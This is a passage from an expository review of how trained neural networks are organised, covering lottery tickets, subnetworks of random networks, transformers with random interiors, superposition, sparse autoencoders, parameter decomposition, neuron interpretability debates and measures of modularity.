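To find out what changes in that early period, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network on the same images, but with different random orderings and alterations of them. They mixed the two sets of final weights, W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, and measured the error as α went from 0 to 1. If the error stays flat, both copies have ended in the same low-error region. When the copies separated at the initial weights, the error of the mixtures rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the small digit classifier. When they separated later, from 3% of the way through training for ResNet-20 and 20% for ResNet-50, the error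 stayed flat. The sparse networks matched the full ones only when the error between their own trained copies also stayed flat.

The initial weights of a standard classifier do not determine which solution it reaches, because the order of the training data can also change the outcome. Two copies that fail the test may still compute their answers the same way, because a curved path of low error may connect them. But the failure, together with the failed resets, fits the view that the initial weights of these networks do little more than make learning possible.

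Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, later managed to reset large networks all the way to their initial weights with a more stable training method. Their tickets seemed to retrain to the same regions as the full network. They concluded that nobody could find these tickets without first training the full network, which suggests that the mask carries information from the finished solution back to the initial network.

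### Networks that work after deletion alone

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, left out the retraining altogether. They never changed a weight, and only chose which ones to delete. Each weight w has a score s, and the network uses the weights with the highest scores in each layer. In the notation used earlier for gradient descent, and leaving out refinements, the scores change by

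Δs = −ε w ∂L/∂w

Each connection's score changes by the step that ordinary training would have applied to its weight, multiplied by that weight. The score rises when the connection would help to reduce the loss, and a deleted weight can return if its score rises far enough.

They applied this to a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights and kept 30% of the weights. The resulting subnetwork classified 73.3% of the test photographs correctly, the same as a trained ResNet-34, which has about as many weights. A fully trained Wide ResNet-50 classifies 78.1% correctly. In this experiment, all the random weights in a layer had the same size and differed only in sign, so no weight could be better than others in its layer because of its size. With ordinary random weights, the subnetwork's accuracy was 68%.

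*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) shows that such subnetworks exist with high probability if the random network is large enough. For any target network with l layers and weights of limited size, a random network with 2l layers and sufficient width will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork whose output differs from the target's by at most ε on every allowed input. The necessary width grows only polynomially with the target's size and with 1/ε.

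The proof builds the target network one weight at a time. A path through a random intermediate neuron has a random strength, and the chance that this is close enough to the desired weight is on the order of ε/d, where d is the number of inputs. With many more than d/ε random neurons, a suitable path almost certainly exists for each weight, and pruning removes the rest. For a single neuron with 100 inputs and ε = 0.01, that means well over 10,000 random neurons. Each layer of the target requires two random layers, so the random network must be twice as deep as the target.

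This proof shows that the structure is present at the start only as one of the many subnetworks that pruning could produce. The theorem holds for every target, so the same random network also contains subnetworks that label every cat a dog. It therefore cannot explain why training produces one structure rather than another. Pruning also makes the useful neurons rather than finding them ready-made, because deleting some of a neuron's incoming weights changes what it responds to. Malach and colleagues showed that deleting whole neurons is much less powerful than deleting single weights, and cannot efficiently reproduce even one ordinary neuron.

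### Why choosing weights is learning

A random network with 1,000 weights has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subnetworks, or about 10³⁰¹, because each weight can be kept or removed. Specifying one of them takes up to 1,000 bits of information, one per weight, even for someone who knows every initial weight exactly.

If the number of surviving weights k is fixed, the choice of which weights survive carries up to log₂ C(1000, k) bits, where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k weights from 1,000. That is about 995 bits for k = 500 and about 282 for k = 50. Ramanujan and colleagues used this argument to explain why their method worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. When it kept nearly all of them, the network's output was random. By the same formula, the mask for Wide ResNet-50, which has 69 million weights, can hold about 61 million bits.

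This information comes from the labelled photographs, by way of the scores. The initial weights cannot supply it, because they were drawn without reference to the task. Choosing which weights to keep is therefore a form of learning. It differs from preformation in Bonnet's sense, where the new part already has its form before anything selects it. The figures are upper limits, since many masks may work equally well and some of the choice may be accidental.

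Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, turned this into a theorem about networks that fit noisy data smoothly. They replace the usual count of parameters with an effective count, which is roughly

surviving weights + information that the mask holds about the data

A ticket with very few weights may still have a large effective parameter count, because training the full network has stored information in the ticket's mask. This would explain why researchers can find tickets after training but have largely failed to find them beforehand. The best-known methods for pruning an untrained network barely do better than deleting weights at random. Kumar and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that training puts more information into the mask than these methods do. Their experiments on neural networks support this assumption.

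### Transformers with random interiors

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only a transformer's embeddings, which turn each token and its position into a list of numbers, and its output layer, which turns the final list into a prediction. They left every weight in between at its random initial value. If such a network learns a task, the untrained layers must already be able to do the necessary processing, given suitably coded inputs.

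They tried four tasks on transformers with two layers. The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.

| Task | Random interior, width 1,024 | Random interior, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value that followed a marker earlier in the input | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
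| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Judging whether brackets balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The marker task resembles completing a repeated pattern, which is what the induction circuit does, and Zhong and Andreas observed a similar mechanism in the network's random interior. One head in the first layer made each value attend to the marker before it, and one in the second layer made the final marker attend to its value. Neither head had been trained, so this is the best evidence that recognisable structure can exist before training.

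But the heads behaved this way only with trained embeddings. When Zhong and Andreas trained the output layer alone, the network scored 17.7% on the marker task and 0.4% on new remainder sums, so training an output layer was not enough to extract the answers. They propose that a wide random network processes information differently along different directions, and that training the embeddings confines the activity to a few directions where the processing happens to suit the task. In the remainder task, ten directions out of 1,024 accounted for 73% of the variation in the embeddings. The ten most variable neurons accounted for 3%, so the useful part of the network was a set of directions spread across many neurons.

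This is again a choice, and it can carry a lot of information from the data. With 199 numbers and a width of 1,024, the token embeddings and the output layer contain more than 400,000 trained values. The wide networks also succeeded consistently from ten different random starts, so they did not need a lucky initialisation. The architecture did matter, since a fully trained LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one token at a time, got only 53% on ten-digit addition.

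Transformers with random interiors did much worse when the task required storing many facts. On arbitrary associations, a fully trained transformer stored 2.88 bits per trained parameter, while a random one stored 0.41. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 predicted text about as well as a fully trained one of width 32. The random transformer wrote mostly grammatical sentences, but its plots made little sense. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training develops the mechanisms they found or builds different ones.

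### Traces of the seed

If a network's initial state biases the organisation that forms during training, two networks that differ only in their seed might still differ after training. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for tracing a trained language model to the seed it started from. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) explained why the method works and tested it further.

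An untrained transformer might seem equally likely to predict any token. Li and colleagues fed random text to an untrained model with 1.2 billion parameters, and with one seed it made the same token its top prediction 10.2% of the time. An even spread over its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give 0.002%. Another seed favoured a different token. (The preference was far weaker in a small model of the Llama type, at 0.09% or less.)

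The bias arises because the usual activation functions let positive values through and suppress negative ones, so even unrelated inputs produce outputs that point partly in the same direction. After one simplified layer, the average similarity between these outputs was 0.31, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction. Attention then averages over many tokens, which preserves the shared part and cancels much of the rest. Averaging over T tokens raises the similarity to T/(T + π − 1), which is 0.98 when T is 128. The random weights determine the shared direction, and therefore which tokens the network is biased towards.

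To test whether a model's initial weights leave a trace after training, Li and colleagues gave two models the same random inputs and checked whether their strongest responses were correlated more than chance would predict. They trained four models from different seeds on about 10 billion tokens of the same text in the same order. Each trained model matched its own untrained version, and none matched the other starting point they compared it with. The correlations were weak but statistically clear. The method also matched Llama-2-7B with its descendants after up to 500 billion tokens of further training. This is weaker evidence about seeds because they compared the descendants with the trained Llama-2-7B, not its initial weights, so the match could come from what the model had learned.

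A trace can identify a network's origin without affecting what the network does. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an attempt to tell models apart by the text they write. Models that differed only in their initial weights, or only in the order of their data, behaved more alike as training continued up to a trillion tokens. With enough data, the particular random initialisation may therefore have little effect on behaviour, even if a test on random inputs can still detect it.

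Attention sinks are better evidence that a network's initial state can bias which structure forms. Many heads in trained language models direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Li and colleagues trace this to an imbalance before training. An untrained head attends about equally to every token it can use, so its output at position i is an average of i items and has variance σ²/i, where σ² is the variance of one item. The variance is therefore largest at the first position. To remove the imbalance, they multiplied each output by √(i/T), where T is now the maximum length of the text. After training, the model had almost no attention sinks and predicted text about as well as a model trained without this change.

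However, the correction stayed in place throughout training, so the experiment changed the architecture as well as the network's initial state. Another correction, multiplying by √i, also evens out the positions, but it reduced attention sinks without eliminating them. The initial imbalance is therefore probably not the whole explanation. Because this imbalance is the same for every seed, it could help explain why attention sinks are common in transformers, but not why two transformers with the same architecture differ.

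## How can the working parts of a trained network be identified?

The useful part of Zhong and Andreas's random transformers was spread across many neurons, so inspecting one neuron at a time would have missed it. Neurons and attention heads are convenient units because the architecture fixes them, but training can give one unit several functions or spread one function across several units. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that the pieces of computation in a language model's attention layers typically span several heads.

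Researchers have to decide what to count as a part of a network. The main candidates are neurons, directions in the space of activations, features from a learned dictionary, and pieces of the weights. Whichever they choose, they assume that the network does not use all of its components on every input. If it did, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, it would have no separable parts to find.

### Neurons that respond to several things

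The simplest way to study a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Sometimes they seem to have nothing in common. In the best-known case, a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used it as an example of a polysemantic neuron, one with several unrelated meanings. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual reading that, as far as anyone could tell, the neuron was not detecting something that cats and cars share.

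Neurons in language models seemed harder to explain. In 2023 a project at OpenAI used the language model GPT-4 to write short explanations of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

### Superposition

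The activations of n neurons are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of activation across the neurons. Olah traces the idea that directions are the meaningful units to a result about word representations, King − Man + Woman = Queen. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction and adds the directions of the features present. If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5).

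A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, by using directions that are not quite at right angles. The smallest interesting case has two neurons and three features, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes as a triangle. The three directions are 120° apart:

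v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If the features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the activations are h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃. A later layer can read feature 1 by multiplying h by v₁, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products. Any two of these directions give −½ when multiplied in this way, so the reading is

v₁ · h = x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

The last two terms are interference from the other features. Whether they do harm depends on how many features are present at once:

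- If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A neuron that replaces negative values with zero turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right.
- If features 1 and 2 are both present, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both features appear at half strength.
- If all three are present, they cancel out and both neurons are at zero.

Superposition therefore works only when features rarely occur together. If each of the three is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, feature 1 occurs alone in 0.99² ≈ 98% of the cases where it is present. High-dimensional spaces can hold vast numbers of nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere much less than the three in the triangle.

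In the triangle, the first neuron's activation depends on all three features and the second's on two, so superposition makes neurons polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles and don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

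### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, researchers have to recover the directions from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train for this purpose. It turns the activations h into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from the list:

f = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training chooses E, D, b and c to minimise the loss

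‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features. λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the researcher will trade for sparsity. Some versions instead fix the number of features that may be active. The researcher then reads the inputs that activate each feature and names it. The researcher can test the name by strengthening the feature and observing how the model's output changes. In one well-known case, a language model kept referring to the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers strengthened the feature they had named after it.

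The researcher also chooses how many features the dictionary holds, which partly determines what parts are found. Suppose a network represents a red car as a "car" direction with strength 4 plus a perpendicular "red" direction with strength 3, and a blue car as the same "car" direction plus the opposite of "red". A dictionary with only one feature will learn something like "car" and leave the colour as error. A larger one could learn "car", "red" and "blue", which describes a red car exactly at a penalty of (4 + 3)λ = 7λ. But it could also learn "red car" and "blue car", which describes each car exactly with a single feature at a penalty of √(4² + 3²)λ = 5λ. The loss therefore favours these compound features, even though the network represents cars and colours separately.

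Researchers call this division of one feature into narrower ones "feature splitting". An even larger dictionary may split "red car" again, and the loss provides no criterion for when to stop splitting.

Results with sparse autoencoders have been mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams got different dictionaries of features from the same model, and that a feature named "God" might also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text or to text with no religious connection. *Methodological disaster zone* cites AxBench, a test of methods for detecting and steering concepts, on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. A sparse autoencoder can also find interpretable features in a network with random weights, so finding them does not prove that a network has learned structure.

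Another problem, raised by Bushnaq and colleagues, is that a sparse autoencoder describes what a layer represents but not how the weights compute it. Transcoders, a related method, imitate the computation, but with simpler functions that differ in form from the network's own. This makes it hard to know which weights to edit to change a behaviour, or whether the imitation will hold on unfamiliar inputs.

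### Pieces of the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights themselves. The weights of one layer form a matrix W, and the method writes it as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Piece c measures how far the input points in the direction V_c and adds that amount of the direction U_c to the output. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can also handle superposition.

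The difficulty is that most matrices can be split in many ways. The matrix that leaves a two-dimensional input unchanged is the sum of one piece that copies the horizontal part and one that copies the vertical part, but any other two directions at right angles would do as well. The weights alone cannot settle which split is right, so the method also uses the network's behaviour on data. It looks for pieces that meet four requirements:

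- Together they add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible matter for any one input.
- On that input, removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

To find out which pieces matter, researchers train a second network that gives each piece an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for each input. They then run the original network with the weights Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ, where each multiplier m_c can be anywhere from g_c to 1. A piece with importance 1 is always kept in full, and removing any fraction of a piece with importance 0 should leave the output unchanged.

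Testing the removal of different combinations of pieces matters because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose a decomposition contains a useless piece P and its opposite, −P. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the unimportant pieces at once would not detect them. Removing only one would change the output and reveal the pair.

Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025 as Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. Each component was as large as the whole network, which made the method too computationally demanding for anything but small examples. Later that year, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced these components with the simple pieces described above and tested removing random combinations of them. Random tests can miss the rare combination that does damage, so their 2026 method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), searches for the removals that harm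 the output most.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Two of the pieces they found work together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features and showed less splitting. They also used the pieces to rewrite by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected.

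The best evidence that parameter decomposition finds real parts comes from small networks whose mechanisms researchers already know. For example, an earlier version of the method identified the induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy version of the repeated-pattern task. Researchers have no known mechanisms to check against in a real language model, and Bushnaq and colleagues concede that one must first accept that it has "ground truth" mechanisms at all. The form UVᵀ also sets the size of each piece in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues provide a way to cluster pieces into larger components, but they rarely needed it to interpret what they found.

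Two later papers build on this method. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) decomposes only the mechanisms that a network uses on a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less computing power. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes activations and weights together, so that each piece of the weights reads and writes features that the network uses. This version works on models with billions of parameters, including Qwen-3-8B.

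### The cat-and-car neuron reread

Dictionaries and decompositions became popular largely because neurons seemed unreadable. Cammarata, who had helped establish that view, rejected it on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the standard examples of polysemanticity and that most neurons can be understood directly. He works at Goodfire, as does half of the VPD team.

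After looking again at images he had seen hundreds of times, Cammarata concluded that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. These cases are better evidence than the original images, because a label invented to cover cats and cars could easily have failed on flames and trains. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes his finding that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred similar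 neurons, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

*Zoom In* also described a car detector whose output spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. The paper interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stores "car" in a combination of neurons that later layers can read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Superposition is useful only if the network later recovers the feature, so this finding removes the main reason for that interpretation.

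Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. If a shortage of neurons had made them hard to interpret, these changes should not have helped. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as a single one for many kinds of car, which larger networks divided into neurons for particular kinds. The smaller networks did not mix unrelated things in one neuron, although superposition predicts that they would.

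This is strong evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's last layer. It also shows that architecture can affect whether a trained network's organisation is legible, as well as whether a given circuit forms. But the evidence comes from one family of image classifiers, and changing the architecture to produce a more legible network doesn't make the original easier to read.

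Cammarata offers an alternative explanation, which he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and can then start responding to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its two meanings unrelated, although each step was small. When he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they too were starting to respond to related things.

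### What counts as one job

Cammarata gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

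The 1.7% figure from 2023 and the 90% figure are not directly comparable, as thezvi points out. The models are different, and having one main job is a looser standard than having a short explanation that predicts most of the variation in activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. It reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model used in 2023, and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Better tools and a different standard must account for the rise from 1.7% to 70%.

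Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that giving each neuron a sensible label could still miss something, because a neuron that detects pointed objects might contribute to something quite different, even dangerous, when it is active together with another neuron.

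Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on which weak activations the researcher ignores. A Titanic neuron, for example, activates strongly for the ship and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. He argues that the exact percentages matter less than why things share a neuron. A researcher can hope to understand related things together, but would first have to separate an arbitrary mixture. His evidence on this point depends little on the activation threshold he chooses. But deciding what is related raises the same problem, because a determined observer can link almost any two things. A proposed link is more convincing if it predicts new inputs, as the V shape did.

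*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes five standards that researchers use for a unit with a single meaning: it responds to a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects one concept, it has a short description, it plays one causal role, or it has no smaller parts. A unit can meet one standard and fail another. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B. One neuron is active for text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about John the Evangelist. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely.

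Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the output, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This does not show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron could add one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others. They also found that changing a model's answer about a fact usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. The part of a network that holds one fact may therefore be a group of neurons, even when each neuron can be interpreted on its own.

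Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable units of computation that can be described concisely. They group the small circuits around a neuron into modes, the different jobs the neuron does in different contexts. One neuron, for instance, mostly deals with Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Modes give the phrase "one main job" a more exact meaning, although someone still has to decide when two circuits belong to the same mode.

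To measure sparsity, Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active neurons for each token, set the rest to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. When they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%), the loss rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more neurons. Explaining a single prediction could therefore take more work in a larger model, even if each of its neurons is easier to describe.

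A transformer could have readable neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running total to which every head and block adds its output, but not among the neurons. She argues that the running total needs compression more because it has to carry information from many layers at once, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. She also notes that VPD found fewer active pieces in the blocks of neurons than there are neurons, which would be unexpected if the neurons were packed with extra features. If she is right, researchers could use neurons as units for computation but would still need directions to describe what passes between layers.

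### Symbols bound to roles

A list of the features present, however accurate, leaves out how they are arranged. If a network only added the directions for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it would represent "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" identically. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test whether networks solve this problem by binding symbols to roles, such as "cats" to the role of subject. Their method is called DISCOVER, and the form of representation they look for is a tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990:

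E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a list of numbers representing a symbol, and rᵢ is a list representing its role. The product fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ is a table containing each number in fᵢ multiplied by each number in rᵢ. The method adds the tables for all the symbols, then uses W and b to transform the total to match the network's activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adopts the same hypothesis and uses it to derive a range of existing interpretability methods.

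McCoy and colleagues began with networks that reverse a list of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses the list into a single vector E, and the other half, the decoder, produces the answer from it. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train the network until it reverses lists correctly.
2. Choose a hypothesis about the roles, such as each letter's position from the left.
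3. Fit the numbers in the equation so that its output is as close as possible to the encoder's vector for each list.
4. Discard the encoder, give the decoder the equation's output for new lists, and count how often it still produces the whole answer correctly.

They trained ten copies of the network and compared five hypotheses about roles.

| Roles | Role of M in Q M Z C | Result for reversal |
|---|---|---|
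| Position from both ends | One letter before, two after | At least 99.98% correct in every copy |
| Position from the right | Third from last | Nearly as good |
| Position from the left | Second | Poor |
| Neighbouring letters | Between Q and Z | Worse than position from both ends |
| No positions | Present | Very poor |

The equation failed when the roles were positions from the left, even though those positions specify the list completely, so it is not flexible enough to fit any choice of roles. Neighbouring letters did worse than positions from both ends despite offering 729 possible roles instead of 21, so extra adjustable numbers do not explain the result. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, the equation without positions worked well.

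They extended the test to copying and to interleaving letters from the two ends of a list, using four architectures. Using positions from both ends as roles gave an average accuracy above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and architecture, and 97.3% in the other. Very different architectures thus arrived at the same general form. Its details varied with the task, as positions from the left generally worked better for copying and positions from the right for reversal.

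A good fit does not show that the network uses exactly these roles. Roles based on positions from both ends would also fit a network that used only positions from the left, because they include those positions. The researcher also has to propose the roles, which is easy for lists of letters but harder for most of what a language model does. The equation describes the finished representation but not how the network computes it. McCoy and colleagues compare this to describing a complete feather without studying how feathers grow.

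A network may not represent symbols and roles as separate parts. With 26 letters and 21 roles there are 546 possible pairs, and a network could in principle store an unrelated direction for each. If the lists fᵢ and rᵢ are long enough, W can reproduce even that arrangement, so a good fit to familiar pairs would not show that the network combines letters and roles systematically. Testing the equation on new pairs can distinguish the two cases. When McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. Dictionary methods could miss this structure, because a sparse autoencoder might list "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as two features without showing what they share.

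That result comes from language models, where McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop to represent the sentence before it. The equation closely approximated the representations of all seven models they examined. In one of them, GPT-OSS-20b, they tested arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They could also edit a sentence by changing its representation. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, and the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

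## How can one tell whether the parts form separate modules?

A list of a network's parts doesn't show whether they work as one system or several. A module is a group of parts that supports one function and can be disabled without harming other functions. This definition concerns function, but connections are easier to study because anyone with a copy of the network can read its weights. Many researchers have therefore started by looking for groups of neurons that are strongly connected to each other and only weakly connected to the rest of the network.

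### Scoring a grouping

Network scientists often score a proposed grouping by its modularity, Q. For a set of points joined by m links,

Q = Σ [L_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

The sum runs over the groups. L_c is the number of links inside group c, and d_c is the number of link ends at its points. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is roughly the share you would expect if the links were redrawn at random and each point kept the same number of links.

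Two triangles joined by one link have seven links in all. Each triangle has three links inside it and seven link ends, six from its own links and one from the joining link. Treating each triangle as a group therefore gives a modularity of Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] ≈ 0.36. Putting all six points into one group gives 0, and moving the point at one end of the joining link into the other triangle's group gives 0.12. The grouping that most people would choose scores highest of the three.

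A high score does not prove that a network has modules, however. A ring of 100 points, each linked to its two neighbours, has no natural boundaries, but cutting it into ten arcs of ten points gives each arc nine inner links and 20 link ends, so Q = 10 × [9/100 − (20/200)²] = 0.80. The formula allows for chance when the grouping is fixed in advance, but researchers usually search for the grouping with the highest score, and a search can usually find good places to cut. They therefore have to compare the score with those from the same search on rewired networks, in which each point keeps its number of links, or on shuffled networks, in which the same weights are in different places. Rewiring the ring only produces other rings, which score about as high, so its score of 0.80 is not evidence of modules.

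### Clusters in trained networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, made this comparison for image classifiers. They treated neurons as points and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a link, and usually had an algorithm divide the neurons into 12 clusters. Instead of Q they used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ W_c/V_c

The score is the sum of W_c/V_c over all clusters, where W_c is the total strength of the links that leave cluster c and V_c is the total strength of the link ends in it. A lower score means better separation. The two triangles score 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29. Dividing the score by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that crosses its boundary, which is 14% here.

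The clearest results came from small networks that Filan and colleagues trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and then pruned to a tenth of their weights. With ten clusters, the networks trained on handwritten digits had an average n-cut of 6.69, which means that about 67% of a cluster's connection strength crossed its boundary. Shuffled versions averaged 7.42, or about 74%. Each of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffles, so the clusters are very unlikely to be an accident, although they are far from separate.

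Filan and colleagues also tested six larger classifiers that other people had trained on photographs, and all six were more clustered than their shuffled versions. Results for other networks were less consistent. A medium-sized classifier was reliably more clustered than its shuffled versions only with both dropout and pruning. Penalties on large weights sometimes increased clustering and sometimes reduced it. One penalty occasionally produced a nearly perfect score because a few neurons had become disconnected from the rest, and Filan and colleagues retrained those networks.

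Pruning might create clusters simply by removing connections. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) tested this by shuffling the surviving weights while keeping the pattern of connections fixed. The resulting networks were more clustered than fully shuffled ones but less clustered than the trained ones, so both the pattern of connections and their strengths contribute to the clustering.

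None of this shows what the clusters do. To investigate, Filan and colleagues trained networks on pairs of digit images placed side by side. In one version, the network had to give the last digit of the two digits' sum, so it could process the halves separately before combining them. In the other, both halves showed the same digit. Networks trained on the sums were more clustered relative to their shuffled versions than networks trained on matching digits, but their raw clustering scores were no better. This is only weak evidence that the clusters correspond to functions.

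### Activity and damage

If a network performs several tasks, researchers can ask which tasks each neuron is involved in. In 2019 Yang and colleagues introduced a measure for recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at each time step. For tasks A and B, the fractional task variance of a neuron is

F = (Var_A − Var_B)/(Var_A + Var_B)

where Var_A is how much the neuron's activity varies between trials of task A. F is 1 if the neuron varies only in task A and −1 if it varies only in task B. At 0.5, its variance is three times as large in task A.

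For more than two tasks, researchers can list each neuron's variance in every task, divide the list by its largest entry, and cluster neurons with similar lists. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applies this method to networks trained on five tasks. Every network had one cluster that was active in all the tasks and others that specialised in one or two. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, first divided each task into periods. For instance, a network may switch from processing a stimulus to remembering it when the stimulus disappears, and several tasks may share the memory step.

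A neuron's activity can vary with a task that does not depend on it, so a claim about modules also needs evidence from damage. If removing some neurons ruins task A but spares task B, the reason may be that A is harder and any damage would affect it first. A double dissociation, in which removing a different group of neurons ruins B but spares A, rules out this explanation.

### Learned masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among weights instead of neurons, since two computations can pass through the same neurons by way of different weights. Their method works as follows:

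1. Train a network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a number l, which sets the probability of keeping it at 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). This probability starts at 0.9.
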